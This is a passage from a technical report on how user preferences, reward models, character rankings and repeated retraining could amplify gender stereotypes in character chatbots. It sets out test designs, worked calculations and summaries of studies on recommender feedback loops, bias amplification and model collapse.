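2. Have people or a model label the stereotyped content in each reply, without seeing which one won.
3. Keep the pairs in which only one reply is stereotyped and the two are similar in length, warmth and fluency.
4. Count how often the stereotyped reply won, then give the same pairs to the reward model and compare its scores.

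Using the same conversation for both replies controls for the user's mood, which carries over from earlier turns. Nie and colleagues found that models trained on user signals relied too much on how satisfied the user already seemed and too little on the latest reply.

The last step checks people's choices and the reward model's scores separately because they can differ. If people choose the stereotyped reply in 50% of matched pairs but the reward model scores it higher on average, the model's preference came from something other than those choices, perhaps the text it was trained on before any ratings. More ratings of the same kind might not remove that preference.

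Strict matching discards many pairs. Regression keeps them all and adjusts for the differences:

log-odds that A beats B = b₁ × (difference in stereotyping) + b₂ × (difference in length) + b₃ × (difference in warmth) + b₄ × (difference in fluency)

b₁ is the advantage of a stereotyped reply when the other differences are zero. The estimate depends on adjusting for those differences correctly. For example, if people like longer replies only up to a point, a straight-line adjustment for length will be wrong.

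Matching on warmth can also hide part of the problem. Suppose stereotyped replies win 58% of all pairs but only 50% of pairs matched on warmth. Users are then rewarding warmth, not the stereotype itself. But if the model mostly writes warmth into its female characters, training will still make them warmer and widen the gap between them and the male characters. Researchers should report both figures, because the unmatched one is a better guide to what training will do and the matched one helps explain why.

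Comparing female and male personas also separates a stereotype from a general taste. Suppose an apologetic reply beats a confident one in 60% of pairs when the assistant is a woman and in 55% when the assistant is a man, which gives log-odds of 0.41 and 0.20. People prefer the apologetic reply in both cases, so only the difference of about 0.2 depends on gender.

### What a 55% win rate would mean

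Suppose that the stereotyped reply wins 55% of matched pairs. Its advantage is

log(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.2

That is a small preference, with the stereotyped reply winning 11 times for every nine wins by the other reply. Few users would notice it in their own choices. The preference's effect on the model depends on how hard the engineers optimise for the score.

A system like Chai's generates four replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. If one of the four is stereotyped and the replies' scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1, the stereotyped reply would be chosen 25% of the time without the advantage and about 30% of the time with it.

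Reinforcement learning can have a larger effect. Engineers usually include a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If training reaches its theoretical optimum and the replies are otherwise equally good,

new odds of a stereotyped reply = old odds × e^(0.2 ÷ β)

If 20% of replies are stereotyped at the start, training to the optimum raises that share to 23% with a strong penalty (β = 1) and to 65% with a weak one (β = 0.1). Real training usually stops before the optimum, but the same preference could still be harmless in one company's pipeline and serious in another's, even before it compounds over several retraining rounds.

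The effect also depends on the signal's weight. If stereotyped replies score 0.2 higher on a reward that makes up a tenth of the total, they gain only 0.02 in the total score, unless the other rewards also favor them. OpenAI's experience suggests testing the combined reward as well as each part, because its new signal did harm partly by weakening the influence of an older one.

A study needs about 780 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error around an observed 55% is about seven points, so the result would be consistent with no preference. With 1,000 pairs, the margin is about three points, which puts the log-odds between roughly 0.08 and 0.33.

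The study must collect many more pairs than it can use. If 10% of replies are stereotyped, only about 18% of pairs will contain exactly one stereotyped reply. If a quarter of those pass the matching, the study needs to start with around 17,000 pairs. Labelling errors also make the effect harder to detect, because a true 55% will look like 53% if the labels are reversed in a fifth of the matched pairs.

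Outsiders rarely have such data. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model came with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Chai is a partial exception, because Irvine and colleagues announced the public release of their anonymised conversations, labels and models. A researcher could write pairs like the two billionaire replies and score them with Chai's reward model. The result would apply to an old system, but it would be based on signals from real users of a character platform.

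### Whose reactions the test counts

A platform that pools all its engagement signals gives the most weight to the people who chat most. Imagine that 10% of users supply 60% of the preference pairs, and that they choose the stereotyped reply 60% of the time. Everyone else chooses it 45% of the time. The pooled result is

0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 45% = 54%

but the average user chooses it only 46.5% of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled pairs would learn to favour the stereotype although 90% of users lean against it. Researchers should calculate the win rate both ways. They should also base the margin of error on the number of users as well as the number of pairs, since 500 choices by one person say little about anyone else.

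The sampling loop, in which dissatisfied users leave, adds to the imbalance. A woman who quits after a demeaning reply adds one failure to the continuation data, while a fan who stays for 200 more messages adds a success for nearly every reply. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes a similar pattern with flattery, in which some people who felt manipulated stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. Any ratings they gave after that would not measure the quality of its conversation.

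Chai's 30-day test suggests a remedy because it followed everyone in each group from the first day, including those who left. A platform could randomly assign new users to two groups and, for one group, give replies with unrequested stereotypes a lower score when choosing which reply to show. It could then compare how many users in each group return after a month.

Paid annotators have different biases. They follow guidelines and read scenes they didn't choose, and Han and colleagues argue that their judgements may not reflect what ordinary users want. An annotator may mark down a sexist line that a fan of the genre would enjoy, or accept one that would insult a user if a character said it to her. Annotators supply the main reward for character chats at Meta, so their preferences matter more there than users' do. If a platform uses both sources, researchers should run the test on each.

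### If users are tired of clichés

Users may also penalise stereotypes. The young Character.AI users who complained that characters turned jealous, contrary to their character cards, and called every user "she" would presumably have chosen a different reply. The same test can detect this. If the stereotyped reply wins 45% of matched pairs, its log-odds are −0.2, and training on those choices will push the model away from the stereotype.

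An overall result near 50% can come from opposite preferences that cancel out. Stereotyped replies might win 58% of pairs in mafia romances and 42% in school stories. If the model can tell the genres apart, it could learn both preferences and become more stereotyped in mafia romances and less so in school stories. Researchers should break the results down by genre, by the character's gender and, where users have agreed to share it, by the user's gender.

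Users' tastes can also change within a chat. A user who likes the first "sweetheart" may find the tenth tedious. Researchers could test for this by comparing win rates early and late in long conversations, but they would need to follow the same users throughout. Otherwise, the late pairs will come only from users who didn't mind the earlier replies enough to leave.

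## Check what ranking does to the mix of characters

A platform can make a stereotype more common in its users' conversations without retraining the chatbot, just by showing some characters to more people than others. The home page, search results, suggested characters and the templates that new authors start from all do this. Blake and colleagues describe how Character.AI also sends users emails from new characters to get them to try more of the library.

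A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. It usually learns from earlier clicks, so it forms its own feedback loop. Researchers have studied this loop for films, music and shopping, but rarely for character chatbots.

### How a small lead grows

Exposure bias arises because users can click only on characters they see. If a kind doctor sits on the fortieth page of results, nobody clicks on him, and a recommender that counts clicks treats him as unwanted. Popularity bias arises when a recommender gives popular characters more prominence than their past clicks justify. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, describes how such biases build up as unbalanced data lead to unbalanced recommendations, which influence what users choose next and unbalance the data further.

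Suppose that a platform has two equally good characters, a cold billionaire and a kind one. By luck, the cold one gets 55 of the first 100 clicks. (If each click were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen more than a third of the time.) The platform then shows each character in proportion to the square of its clicks in the last round, so the cold billionaire's share of exposure is

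55² ÷ (55² + 45²) = 3,025 ÷ 5,050 ≈ 60%

Users like the two equally, so clicks follow exposure and the next round starts from 60 to 40.

| Round | Cold billionaire | Kind billionaire |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% |

The chatbot and the users' tastes haven't changed, but anyone who sampled the chats in round 3 would conclude that people overwhelmingly want cold billionaires. A company that trained on those chats would teach its next model the same thing.

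The square matters. If exposure follows clicks raised to the power *k*, then

new odds = old odds^*k*

With *k* = 1, the lucky lead stays at 55 to 45, and with *k* below 1 it shrinks. A "top ten" list is much steeper than a square, because it gives the eleventh character no exposure.

Random exposure slows the process. If the platform fills a fifth of the places at random, the cold billionaire's share reaches 69% in round 3 instead of 83%, and levels off at about 89%. If half the places are random, his lead slowly disappears.

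### What happens in simulations

Much of the evidence comes from simulations, because outsiders can rarely change a real platform's ranking. The results depend on what the researchers assume about users.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) assumed that recommendations change people's tastes. Each simulated recommender showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A click moved the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and no click moved it equally in the other direction. Every recommender except one that chose at random soon narrowed its choices to the five items whose appeal grew most with exposure.

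The team calls a system degenerate if the user's interests drift arbitrarily far from where they began. A simple version of their theory shows when this happens to an item that the system keeps showing:

next interest = (1 + *k*) × current interest + *b*

Here *k* and *b* are constants. If *k* is above 0, interest grows exponentially. If *k* is between −2 and 0, it settles at a stable level. A user who is bored by the tenth "sweetheart" character is closer to the second case, so whether a taste for domineering characters keeps growing depends on *k*, which nobody has measured.

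Jiang and colleagues recommend continuous random exploration and a steady supply of new items. In one test, larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift, but a small amount sped it up because it helped the recommender find the most habit-forming items.

Choices can also narrow when tastes stay the same. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes, which the users themselves knew almost perfectly. Each user chose one item per round, favouring those near the top of the list. The researchers measured how similar two users' choices were:

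overlap = items both users chose ÷ items either user chose

They then compared this overlap with what perfect recommendations would produce. When the recommender trained only once, users' choices became slightly too similar, but the excess then faded. When it retrained after every round, their choices kept converging without a matching gain in benefit. The users who benefited least generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour.

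In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) tested whether the feedback loop affects women and men differently. They started with a million real film ratings from 6,040 people. Men had supplied 75% of the ratings. Over 20 rounds, three recommenders suggested films, and simulated users added some of them to their profiles. With all three recommenders, the average popularity of the suggested films rose. Women's profiles drifted further from their original mix of genres than men's did, and moved towards the original average for all users, which men's ratings dominated.

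That result is partly built into the design, because the simulated users chose films by their position in the list, whatever the genre. A simulated woman couldn't turn down a film that didn't suit her. Mansoury and colleagues also point out that, as in a feature loop, the drift was in the system's record of people's tastes rather than in the tastes themselves.

A newer simulation suggests the effect varies a lot. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, and retrained eight recommenders monthly for two simulated years. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when a few items take everything. For one recommender on the Amazon data, it was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. On the Last.fm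 data, the differences were small. In both cases concentration grew more slowly over time, so the runaway lead in the billionaire example isn't inevitable.

Individual users' choices also narrowed over time, but this happened at every level of reliance on the recommender, from 0% to 100%, so the recommender can't be the only cause. Auditors need a comparison group without recommendations, or they may blame the ranking for habits that people would have formed anyway.

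### Women's place in music recommendations

Music recommendation offers the closest parallel for gender balance in character rankings. *Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) tested a widely used recommender on the listening histories of about 112,000 Last.fm users. Women made up 25.3% of the artists users had listened to and 25.4% of the artists recommended to them, so a simple count would show no bias. But on average, the first man appeared between first and second place, and the first woman at about eighth. People mostly choose from the top of a list, so women got less exposure than their share of the recommendations suggested.

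A list of the most popular tracks, the same for everyone, had the opposite imbalance, with 67% of the recommended tracks by women. A few hits can determine the make-up of such a list, regardless of what is in the whole catalogue. Because use of Character.AI is so concentrated, a handful of characters could skew its home page in either direction.

The researchers then simulated 20 rounds in which users listened to everything in their top ten and the recommender retrained. To counter the imbalance, they moved every male artist down a fixed number of places. Moving men down seven places gave women and men fairly balanced positions over time and raised women's share by almost two percentage points, but it lowered a standard measure of ranking accuracy by 4.9%. Moving them down 20 places raised the share by more than six points and lowered accuracy by 15%. The system needed less correction in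 later rounds because it had begun to recommend more women on its own.

A follow-up, *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024), compared four models of how users choose, including one in which users were 10% more likely to listen to men. The choice of model had little effect on women's exposure, while re-ranking had a large effect. The imbalance was there from the start and changed little over the five rounds of retraining. This is weaker evidence of amplification than the term "feedback loop" implies, although a stronger user preference or more rounds might have changed the result.

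Re-ranking characters would be harder, because moving male characters down would also demote the shy classmate and the kind doctor. To demote a stereotype, a platform would have to identify the combination of gender and power and decide how much of it users should see.

### Evidence from live platforms

Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy for bias over repeated retraining or on live users. Ten of these included a live test, but only three of the ten measured fairness, by the review's classification. The other seven measured performance, such as how often people clicked. We therefore know much more about whether these remedies hurt business than about whether they help the groups concerned.

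Some recent field experiments fit the simulations. In a test on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election, feeds that ranked posts by engagement amplified contentious content (Northwestern University, 2026). Users saw less of it if their feed was chronological or designed to show them more varied content.

Other results are harder to reconcile with a loop that only entrenches what is already popular. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a 2022 experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For a week, the platform slightly boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. The boost applied only to randomly chosen users between 1 and 5 a.m., and it stopped once a user had received one such video.

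Late-night use among the treated users rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content for them to reveal that they liked it. The boost led those people to click on it, and the recommender adjusted to their clicks.

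This supports the idea of exposure bias, but here the feedback loop corrected an error once someone intervened. The explanation is inferred from how feeds and behaviour changed, and the effects are surprisingly large for one extra video. If the explanation is right, a brief promotion could have lasting effects on a character platform too. Featuring mafia boyfriends or kind doctors for a week might change the suggestions for months.

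Turning a ranking off may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching people to the algorithmic feed increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions towards conservative positions, but switching people off it had no comparable effect. So an auditor who turns off recommendations and sees no change in what users choose can't conclude that the recommendations had no effect.

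None of these experiments measured gender stereotypes. The wider field evidence is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite some experiments in which recommendations broadened people's choices and others in which recommendations narrowed them.

### What carries over to characters

The basic mechanism should carry over to character platforms, because their users also can't choose characters they never see. But several of the simulations' assumptions don't fit these platforms.

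If a company trains its model on its most popular chats, the next version may play every character differently. A kind doctor whom few users chose might pick up the billionaire's manner, whereas a film stays the same however few people watch it. Ranking could therefore affect users who never open a featured character. This is an inference, since no study has followed a ranking change through to a chatbot's replies.

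Chaney and colleagues also let each user choose an item only once, but someone may talk to the same character every night. Music listening is a better model of this repeated use. In Barlacchi and colleagues' Last.fm simulation, the top artists gained almost no new listeners, and their growth came mainly from existing ones. A character's message count could likewise rise without the stereotype reaching anyone new.

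New characters also help less than new films might. Jiang and colleagues' solution, a growing pool, assumes that new additions don't depend on what is already popular. If people who create characters copy what they see on the home page, they will add more billionaires to the pool.

### Compare exposure with supply

The first check is whether the platform shows a stereotype more often than its authors write it:

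exposure ratio = share of showings with the stereotype ÷ share of available characters with the stereotype

If domineering men make up 16% of the available characters and 24% of those on users' home pages, the ratio is 1.5. "Available" should mean characters the recommender could have chosen, after any safety filters. Comparing popular cards with random ones can't replace this check, because a character's popularity reflects both the platform's choices and the users'.

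As the music study showed, position matters as well as number. One common method, which Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer also used, gives lower places less weight on a logarithmic scale. In its usual form,

weight = 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1)

First place has a weight of 1 and tenth place about 0.29. If three of ten characters are domineering men, they get about 47% of the estimated attention in the top three places and 20% in the bottom three. A platform can replace these weights with its own data on how often users look at each place.

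Outsiders can estimate exposure with test accounts. They would create new accounts that differ only in declared gender or age, make the same clicks on each, and record which characters appear on the home page, in search results and in emails over a few weeks. Each group needs several accounts because even identical accounts may see different pages by chance. New accounts don't show what long-standing users see, so screenshots from volunteers would also help.

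### Fill some places at random

A high exposure ratio doesn't show that the ranking is at fault. Stoecker and colleagues note that popularity can reflect quality, and that it is hard to tell quality from a lead the system created. Showing characters at random can separate the two.

Suppose the platform reserves one place on each home page for a randomly chosen character. Domineering men will get 16% of these showings, which is their share of the supply. If they also get 16% of the clicks there, users find them no more appealing than other characters, and the surplus on the rest of the page comes from the ranking. If they get 24% of the clicks, users prefer them, and the ranking reflects demand.

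The platform needs about 8,100 showings of each kind of character to have an 80% chance of telling a 6% click rate from a 5% one. Around 51,000 random showings, a small number for a platform with millions of users, would include enough of domineering men. A click measures only the appeal of the name, picture and opening lines, so the test should also record whether people continue the chat and come back.

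The sleep-reminder experiment is a warning that the recommender may learn from the test itself. A better design has three groups of users:

- The first group gets the usual ranking.
- The second gets random places, but the recommender doesn't train on the clicks from them.
- The third gets random places, and the recommender does train on those clicks.

Comparing the first two groups shows how users respond to a different mix, and comparing the last two shows what the recommender learns from that response. Each group needs its own copy of the recommender, because clicks from one group would otherwise change what the others see and hide part of the effect. The platform should keep measuring for several weeks after the random placements end.

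### Test templates and automatic cards

A template affects the supply of characters before any ranking takes place. Imagine that 70% of the CEOs that authors write are men. The platform then introduces a "CEO" template that says "he", and 40% of authors use it unchanged. The share of men becomes

0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 70% = 82%

The exposure ratio would not show this 12-point rise. If 82% of the CEOs on the home page are also men, the ratio is 1, because the template has already changed the baseline.

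Auditors should therefore collect every template, example character and suggested opening line, and code them with the same definitions they use for users' cards. There may be only a few dozen, so auditors can read them all. They should also record how many authors start from each one, since a popular template can matter more than 20 unused ones.

If a platform can write cards automatically, researchers can run the sparse-card and swap tests on that feature, with requests such as "a boss" and "a female boss". They should save the generated text before an author edits it, because the published card doesn't show which details came from the model.

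To measure how much the suggestions influence authors, the platform can randomly offer half its new authors the usual template and the other half a blank form. It should compare all the characters the two groups publish, including those by authors who ignored the template. If it compared only template users with non-users, it could mistake authors' tastes for the template's effect, because people who choose a template may already have wanted that kind of character.

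## Estimate what repeated retraining does

A stereotyped reply that wins 55% of otherwise equal pairs has a log-odds advantage of about 0.2. One round of training on such a preference does little harm. But companies retrain often, and each new model writes the replies that users and reward models choose from next. Over many rounds, the advantage could build up, level off or disappear. A short calculation shows what the outcome depends on.

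### A round-by-round model

Suppose that 20% of a model's replies to a fixed set of cards are stereotyped, and that each retraining round multiplies the odds of such a reply by e^0.2, or about 1.22. Then

odds after *t* rounds = starting odds × e^(0.2 × *t*)

The odds of a stereotyped reply start at 0.25, or one for every four other replies. They rise to 0.68 after five rounds, when 40% of replies are stereotyped, and to 1.85 after ten rounds, when 65% are.

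Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derived this multiplier in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They considered a generator whose users pick a favourite from several outputs, as Midjourney users pick one of four images, and whose next version trains only on the favourites. If users choose from a very large number of candidates and one output scores 0.2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e^0.2 per round. They also proved that *t* such rounds have the same effect as running reinforcement learning once, to its optimum, with a penalty of β = 1 ÷ *t*. Ten rounds therefore lead to the same 65% as the single run with β = 0.1 in the earlier example.

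The effect is weaker with fewer candidates, because a stereotyped reply more often competes against other stereotyped replies. When the advantage is small, about (*K* − 1) ÷ *K* of it remains with *K* candidates, which is half with two candidates and three-quarters with four. The share of stereotyped replies after ten rounds would then be about 40% with two candidates and 53% with four.

Anchor data also slow the growth. If they make up 30% of each round's training data and 20% of them are stereotyped,

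next share = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × share among the selected replies

The table compares this with three cases that have no anchor data.

| Round | Advantage 0.2 | Advantage 0.2, 30% anchor data | No preference | Advantage −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 22% | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 40% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 30% | 20% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 30% | 20% | Under 1% |

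With anchor data, the share settles near 30%, where the anchor data lower it as much as the selection raises it. The share would settle at about 62% with 10% anchor data and at about 24% with 50%.

If users have no preference, the share stays at 20% on average, but chance can still move it. With 1,000 training replies per round, the share typically moves up or down by 1.3 points in one round and by about 4 points over ten. With a million replies per round, the movement is negligible. If users dislike the stereotype, retraining gradually removes it, although 30% anchor data would keep the share at about 15%.

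The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Every reply is either stereotyped or not, and is otherwise as good as the rest.
- Users' preference stays the same in every round.
- They choose from many candidates.
- The new model reproduces the share in its training data exactly.
- Apart from anchor data, all the training data come from the latest model.
- Nothing else in training, such as safety examples, affects the stereotype.
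- People keep writing the same kinds of cards.

Nobody has checked these assumptions on a character platform, so the percentages illustrate how the process works and don't forecast what a company will see.

A constant preference is among the least realistic of these assumptions. If users tire of the stereotype, and its advantage reaches zero once half of all replies contain it, the share stops at 50%. If they come to expect it, the share grows faster than in the table. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses the second possibility. In its model, users' tastes move a little towards whatever the generator produces after each round. Without outside data, the system can end up producing only one kind of output, and a kind that starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' tastes will become the only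 one produced. With enough outside data, the system settles on the same mix of outputs wherever it starts.

However, the constants in the proof imply that "enough" outside data means more than five-sixths of the mix, even if users choose almost at random. Less may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Sixteen rounds of labelling photographs

The simple model also assumes that training reproduces the share in the data. Zhao and colleagues had already found that one round of training can exaggerate that share. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) used the same collection of photographs to test what happens when such a model labels the training data for later models.

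The experiment simulated a program that suggests tags for people's photos. Some users accept the tags and post the photos online, and the developer later collects the tagged photos to train the next version. The experiment began with 20,000 photographs labelled by people. Each round added 5,000 more, of which people labelled *m* and the current model labelled *k*. A new model was then trained from scratch on everything collected so far.

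Taori and Hashimoto studied activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the people in the original labels, 70% on average. The first model labelled 90% of the people in these scenes as women. After 16 rounds, this share rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when it supplied half. In activities where men were the majority, the predictions became more male.

The first training run, before any feedback, contributed about as much to this amplification as the 16 feedback rounds that followed. It multiplied the ratio of women to men by about 3.9, and the 16 rounds with 80% model labels multiplied it by another 3.6. In percentage points, the first run contributed most of the increase, but that measure understates the later rounds because percentages have little room to grow near 100%.

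Taori and Hashimoto also proved a limit on how far bias can grow. Suppose a newly trained model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ. If the model supplies 80% of the new data, then at most 80% of the first round's excess carries over into the next, 64% into the one after that, and so on. The total is at most

δ × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5δ

or, in general, δ × (*m* + *k*) ÷ *m*. With half the labels from people, the limit is 2δ. A steady supply of human data therefore keeps the bias bounded however many rounds there are.

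The limit is useful only when δ is small. In the photographs, δ was about 20 points, so the limit with 80% model labels was 100 points above the original 70%. That is more than 100%, so it rules nothing out. In an easier task, recognising animals and vehicles in images, half of which were of dogs, δ was tiny. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points with 80% model labels and 0.3 points with 50%. The model's accuracy improved over the same rounds because it had more data, so a company that tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase.

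This result can be used to check the round-by-round model. An advantage of 0.2 changes the share by at most 5 points per round, so with 30% anchor data the total change is at most 5 ÷ 0.3, or about 17 points. The calculated rise from 20% to 30% is 10 points, well within that limit.

### Why the way a model picks its words matters

Taori and Hashimoto explain the difference between their tasks with an example. In a set of photographs of women in healthcare, two-thirds of the women are nurses, the rest are doctors, and the pictures don't show which are which. A model that always gives the most likely answer will label every woman a nurse. A model that samples, choosing each answer as often as it occurred in training, will label two-thirds of them nurses and leave the proportions in the next data set unchanged.

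They tested this on text by having GPT-2, a small early language model, complete sentences from a collection in which 23% of the continuations were toxic. Each round added 5,000 examples, 80% of them written by the model. One version sampled each word from the most probable options, and the other used beam search, which looks for the most likely continuation as a whole.

| After 13 rounds | Sampling | Beam search |
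|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | 14.5%, unchanged | Down from 14.5% to 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per text (a sign of repetition) | Up from 0.4 to 0.6 | Up from 2.5 to 5.7 |

Beam search made the text more repetitive and less toxic. Both changes extended errors in the first model, which was already less toxic than its data. Taori and Hashimoto stabilised beam search by training the model five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its examples. Quotation marks then fell to 0.8 per text, but the model became far worse at predicting new text.

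Chatbots usually sample, but often at a reduced "temperature", a setting that favours the likelier words. If we apply it to whole replies for simplicity,

new odds = old odds^(1 ÷ temperature)

The same rule turned a lucky lead into dominance in the ranking example. At a temperature of 0.7, a trait that appears in 60% of replies rises to 64% after one round and 92% after five, even if users don't care about it. A trait that starts at 20% falls to 12% after one round and soon disappears.

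Low temperatures therefore exaggerate associations that already appear in most replies. They could, for example, amplify Llama 3.1-70B's skew toward men, who made up 78% of the people it invented. A rarer stereotype, such as one that appears in a fifth of replies, would spread only if users or the reward model favored it.

### Bias that grows without a preference

Several experiments have retrained models on their own output, without users. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied two types of chains of image models. In one, each classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels. In the other, each image generator learned from the previous generator's images, and classifiers then trained on those images.

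Over 40 generations, the classifiers lost 10 to 15 points of accuracy on two datasets of coloured digits, in which colour represented a social group. On one of them, two measures of unfairness between the groups each rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a chain of generators trained on celebrities' faces, the smaller gender group eventually disappeared from the pictures. The direction of the change was hard to predict. One generator's digits all came to resemble an 8, which happened to favour one class of answers but left the balance of colours intact.

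The researchers then scored each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones. Its accuracy now looked close to 100% and its fairness nearly perfect, because both models had made the same mistakes. Replacing half the synthetic data with real data slowed the decline considerably. Balancing each training batch more evenly across every combination of group and label also helped, but less when half the data were already real.

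Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a similar test with text in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 biographies from 28 professions, had it write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. To measure bias, they had the model choose a real person's profession from two options, such as nurse and physician, and compared how often it was right for men and for women. A higher bias score means a bigger gap.

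The score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 in the chain where each model continued from the last and completed the openings of real biographies. The model recognised nurses more easily when they were women and professors more easily when they were men, and both gaps grew along the chain. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the model's general quality visibly declines.

The figures are stronger evidence for the growth than for its timing. Over the same five rounds, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 42% to 32%, while guessing scores 25%. The evidence of good quality was that the model got better at predicting its training text, but the model had written more and more of that text itself, which made it easier to predict. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap rose to 18.8 in round two, then fell to 13.5.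 By then, its MMLU score was no better than guessing.

A variant that restarted every round from the same base model gave more convincing results. The gap still rose, to 17.9 or 18.9 depending on the writing method, while MMLU scores fell by only 3 to 5 points. But the experiment used one small model, and the main results have no margins of error. They also partly conflict with *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, in which most traits held steady or weakened under self-training.

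Iterated learning, a theory from the study of human culture, helps explain how a bias could grow without a preference. Each learner picks up a skill or a language from examples produced by the previous learner. If every learner interprets ambiguous examples using the same slight prior belief, that belief influences the result again at every step, much like the e^0.2 in the simple model, until it dominates.

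Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, proved this for idealised learners and tested it on language models. In one experiment, models saw which objects turned on a light and wrote down a rule, which they then used to produce examples for the next round. The researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an irrelevant instruction to turn off the screen afterwards. Over the rounds, the models became more confident that the screen didn't turn on the light, especially when the examples gave little evidence either way. A character card with few details leaves similar room for a model's prior associations.

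In another experiment, a model invented acronyms using its own earlier ones as examples. When 4 of the original 20 acronyms were common words, the share of common words rose to about 94%. When a filter kept only uncommon acronyms as examples for the next round, the share ended at 25%. The effect of a model's prior bias therefore depends on which outputs the company selects between rounds.

Ren and colleagues also tested training that changes the model itself. They repeatedly trained Llama 2 on preference pairs drawn from its own replies, with another model judging helpfulness. The replies kept getting longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers restrained the growth, but pushing this too far made the replies less helpful. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a character platform's pipeline, although length bias is much easier to notice and correct than a stereotype.

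*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) extends the idea to fine-tuning on ordinary text, with 50,000 passages handed from one generation to the next. It argues that passing on this much text slows the amplification of a bias but doesn't stop it.

### Keeping old data

Model collapse is the decline in quality as successive models are trained on their predecessors' output. Rare words and ideas tend to disappear first, because a finite sample may miss them and the next model can't learn what is missing from its training data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes this as a gradual loss of information about the real data.

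The effect of repeated retraining depends on whether the company keeps its old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. In some chains, each model's stories replaced the previous data, and in others they were added to the original stories and all those generated since. When the data was replaced, the models got steadily worse at predicting unseen original stories, and the decline was faster at a low sampling temperature. When the data accumulated, the error stayed the same or fell.

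For a simple statistical model, the error provably grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's synthetic data replaces the earlier data, but stays below a fixed limit if it is added to the earlier data. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), a model trained on the accumulated mix can still do worse than one trained on the real data alone.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured prediction error, not stereotypes, and the two can behave differently. In their image experiment with accumulated data, generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender but lost smaller details such as glasses. If a character model lost detail in the same way, it might still produce female characters, but fewer unusual ones.

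The round-by-round model suggests that accumulating data slows the rise in stereotyped replies but doesn't stop it. If a company keeps all its data and adds an equal-sized batch of selected replies each round, with the same advantage of 0.2, about 28% of the accumulated data would be stereotyped after ten rounds, compared with 65% if each batch replaced the last. The share would reach about 37% after 100 rounds and keep rising very slowly, because the original data become an ever smaller part of the total. Including a fixed share of anchor data in every round would put a limit on the stereotyped share.

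### When audiences differ

So far, we have considered one model learning from one group of users. If competing platforms attract different users, their models could diverge. Törnberg and colleagues studied this process in politics and call it a spiral, in which people choose the model that suits them, the model learns from them, and it then suits them even better.

The evidence for the first step comes from a separate experiment with 1,884 Americans. In the initial task, Democrats and Republicans differed by 10.3 percentage points in which model they chose. When participants were paid for accurate answers, the gap was 19.9 points. Participants returned to a model they had already preferred in 71% of cases.

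For the second step, Törnberg and colleagues trained one copy in each pair on an audience of 90% Democrats and the other on an audience of 90% Republicans. The copies' answers differed on 41% of the test questions for Qwen, 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. In all five runs for each model, the copy trained on the mostly Democratic audience gave the more Democratic answers overall. Gentler training cut the share of differing answers to 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

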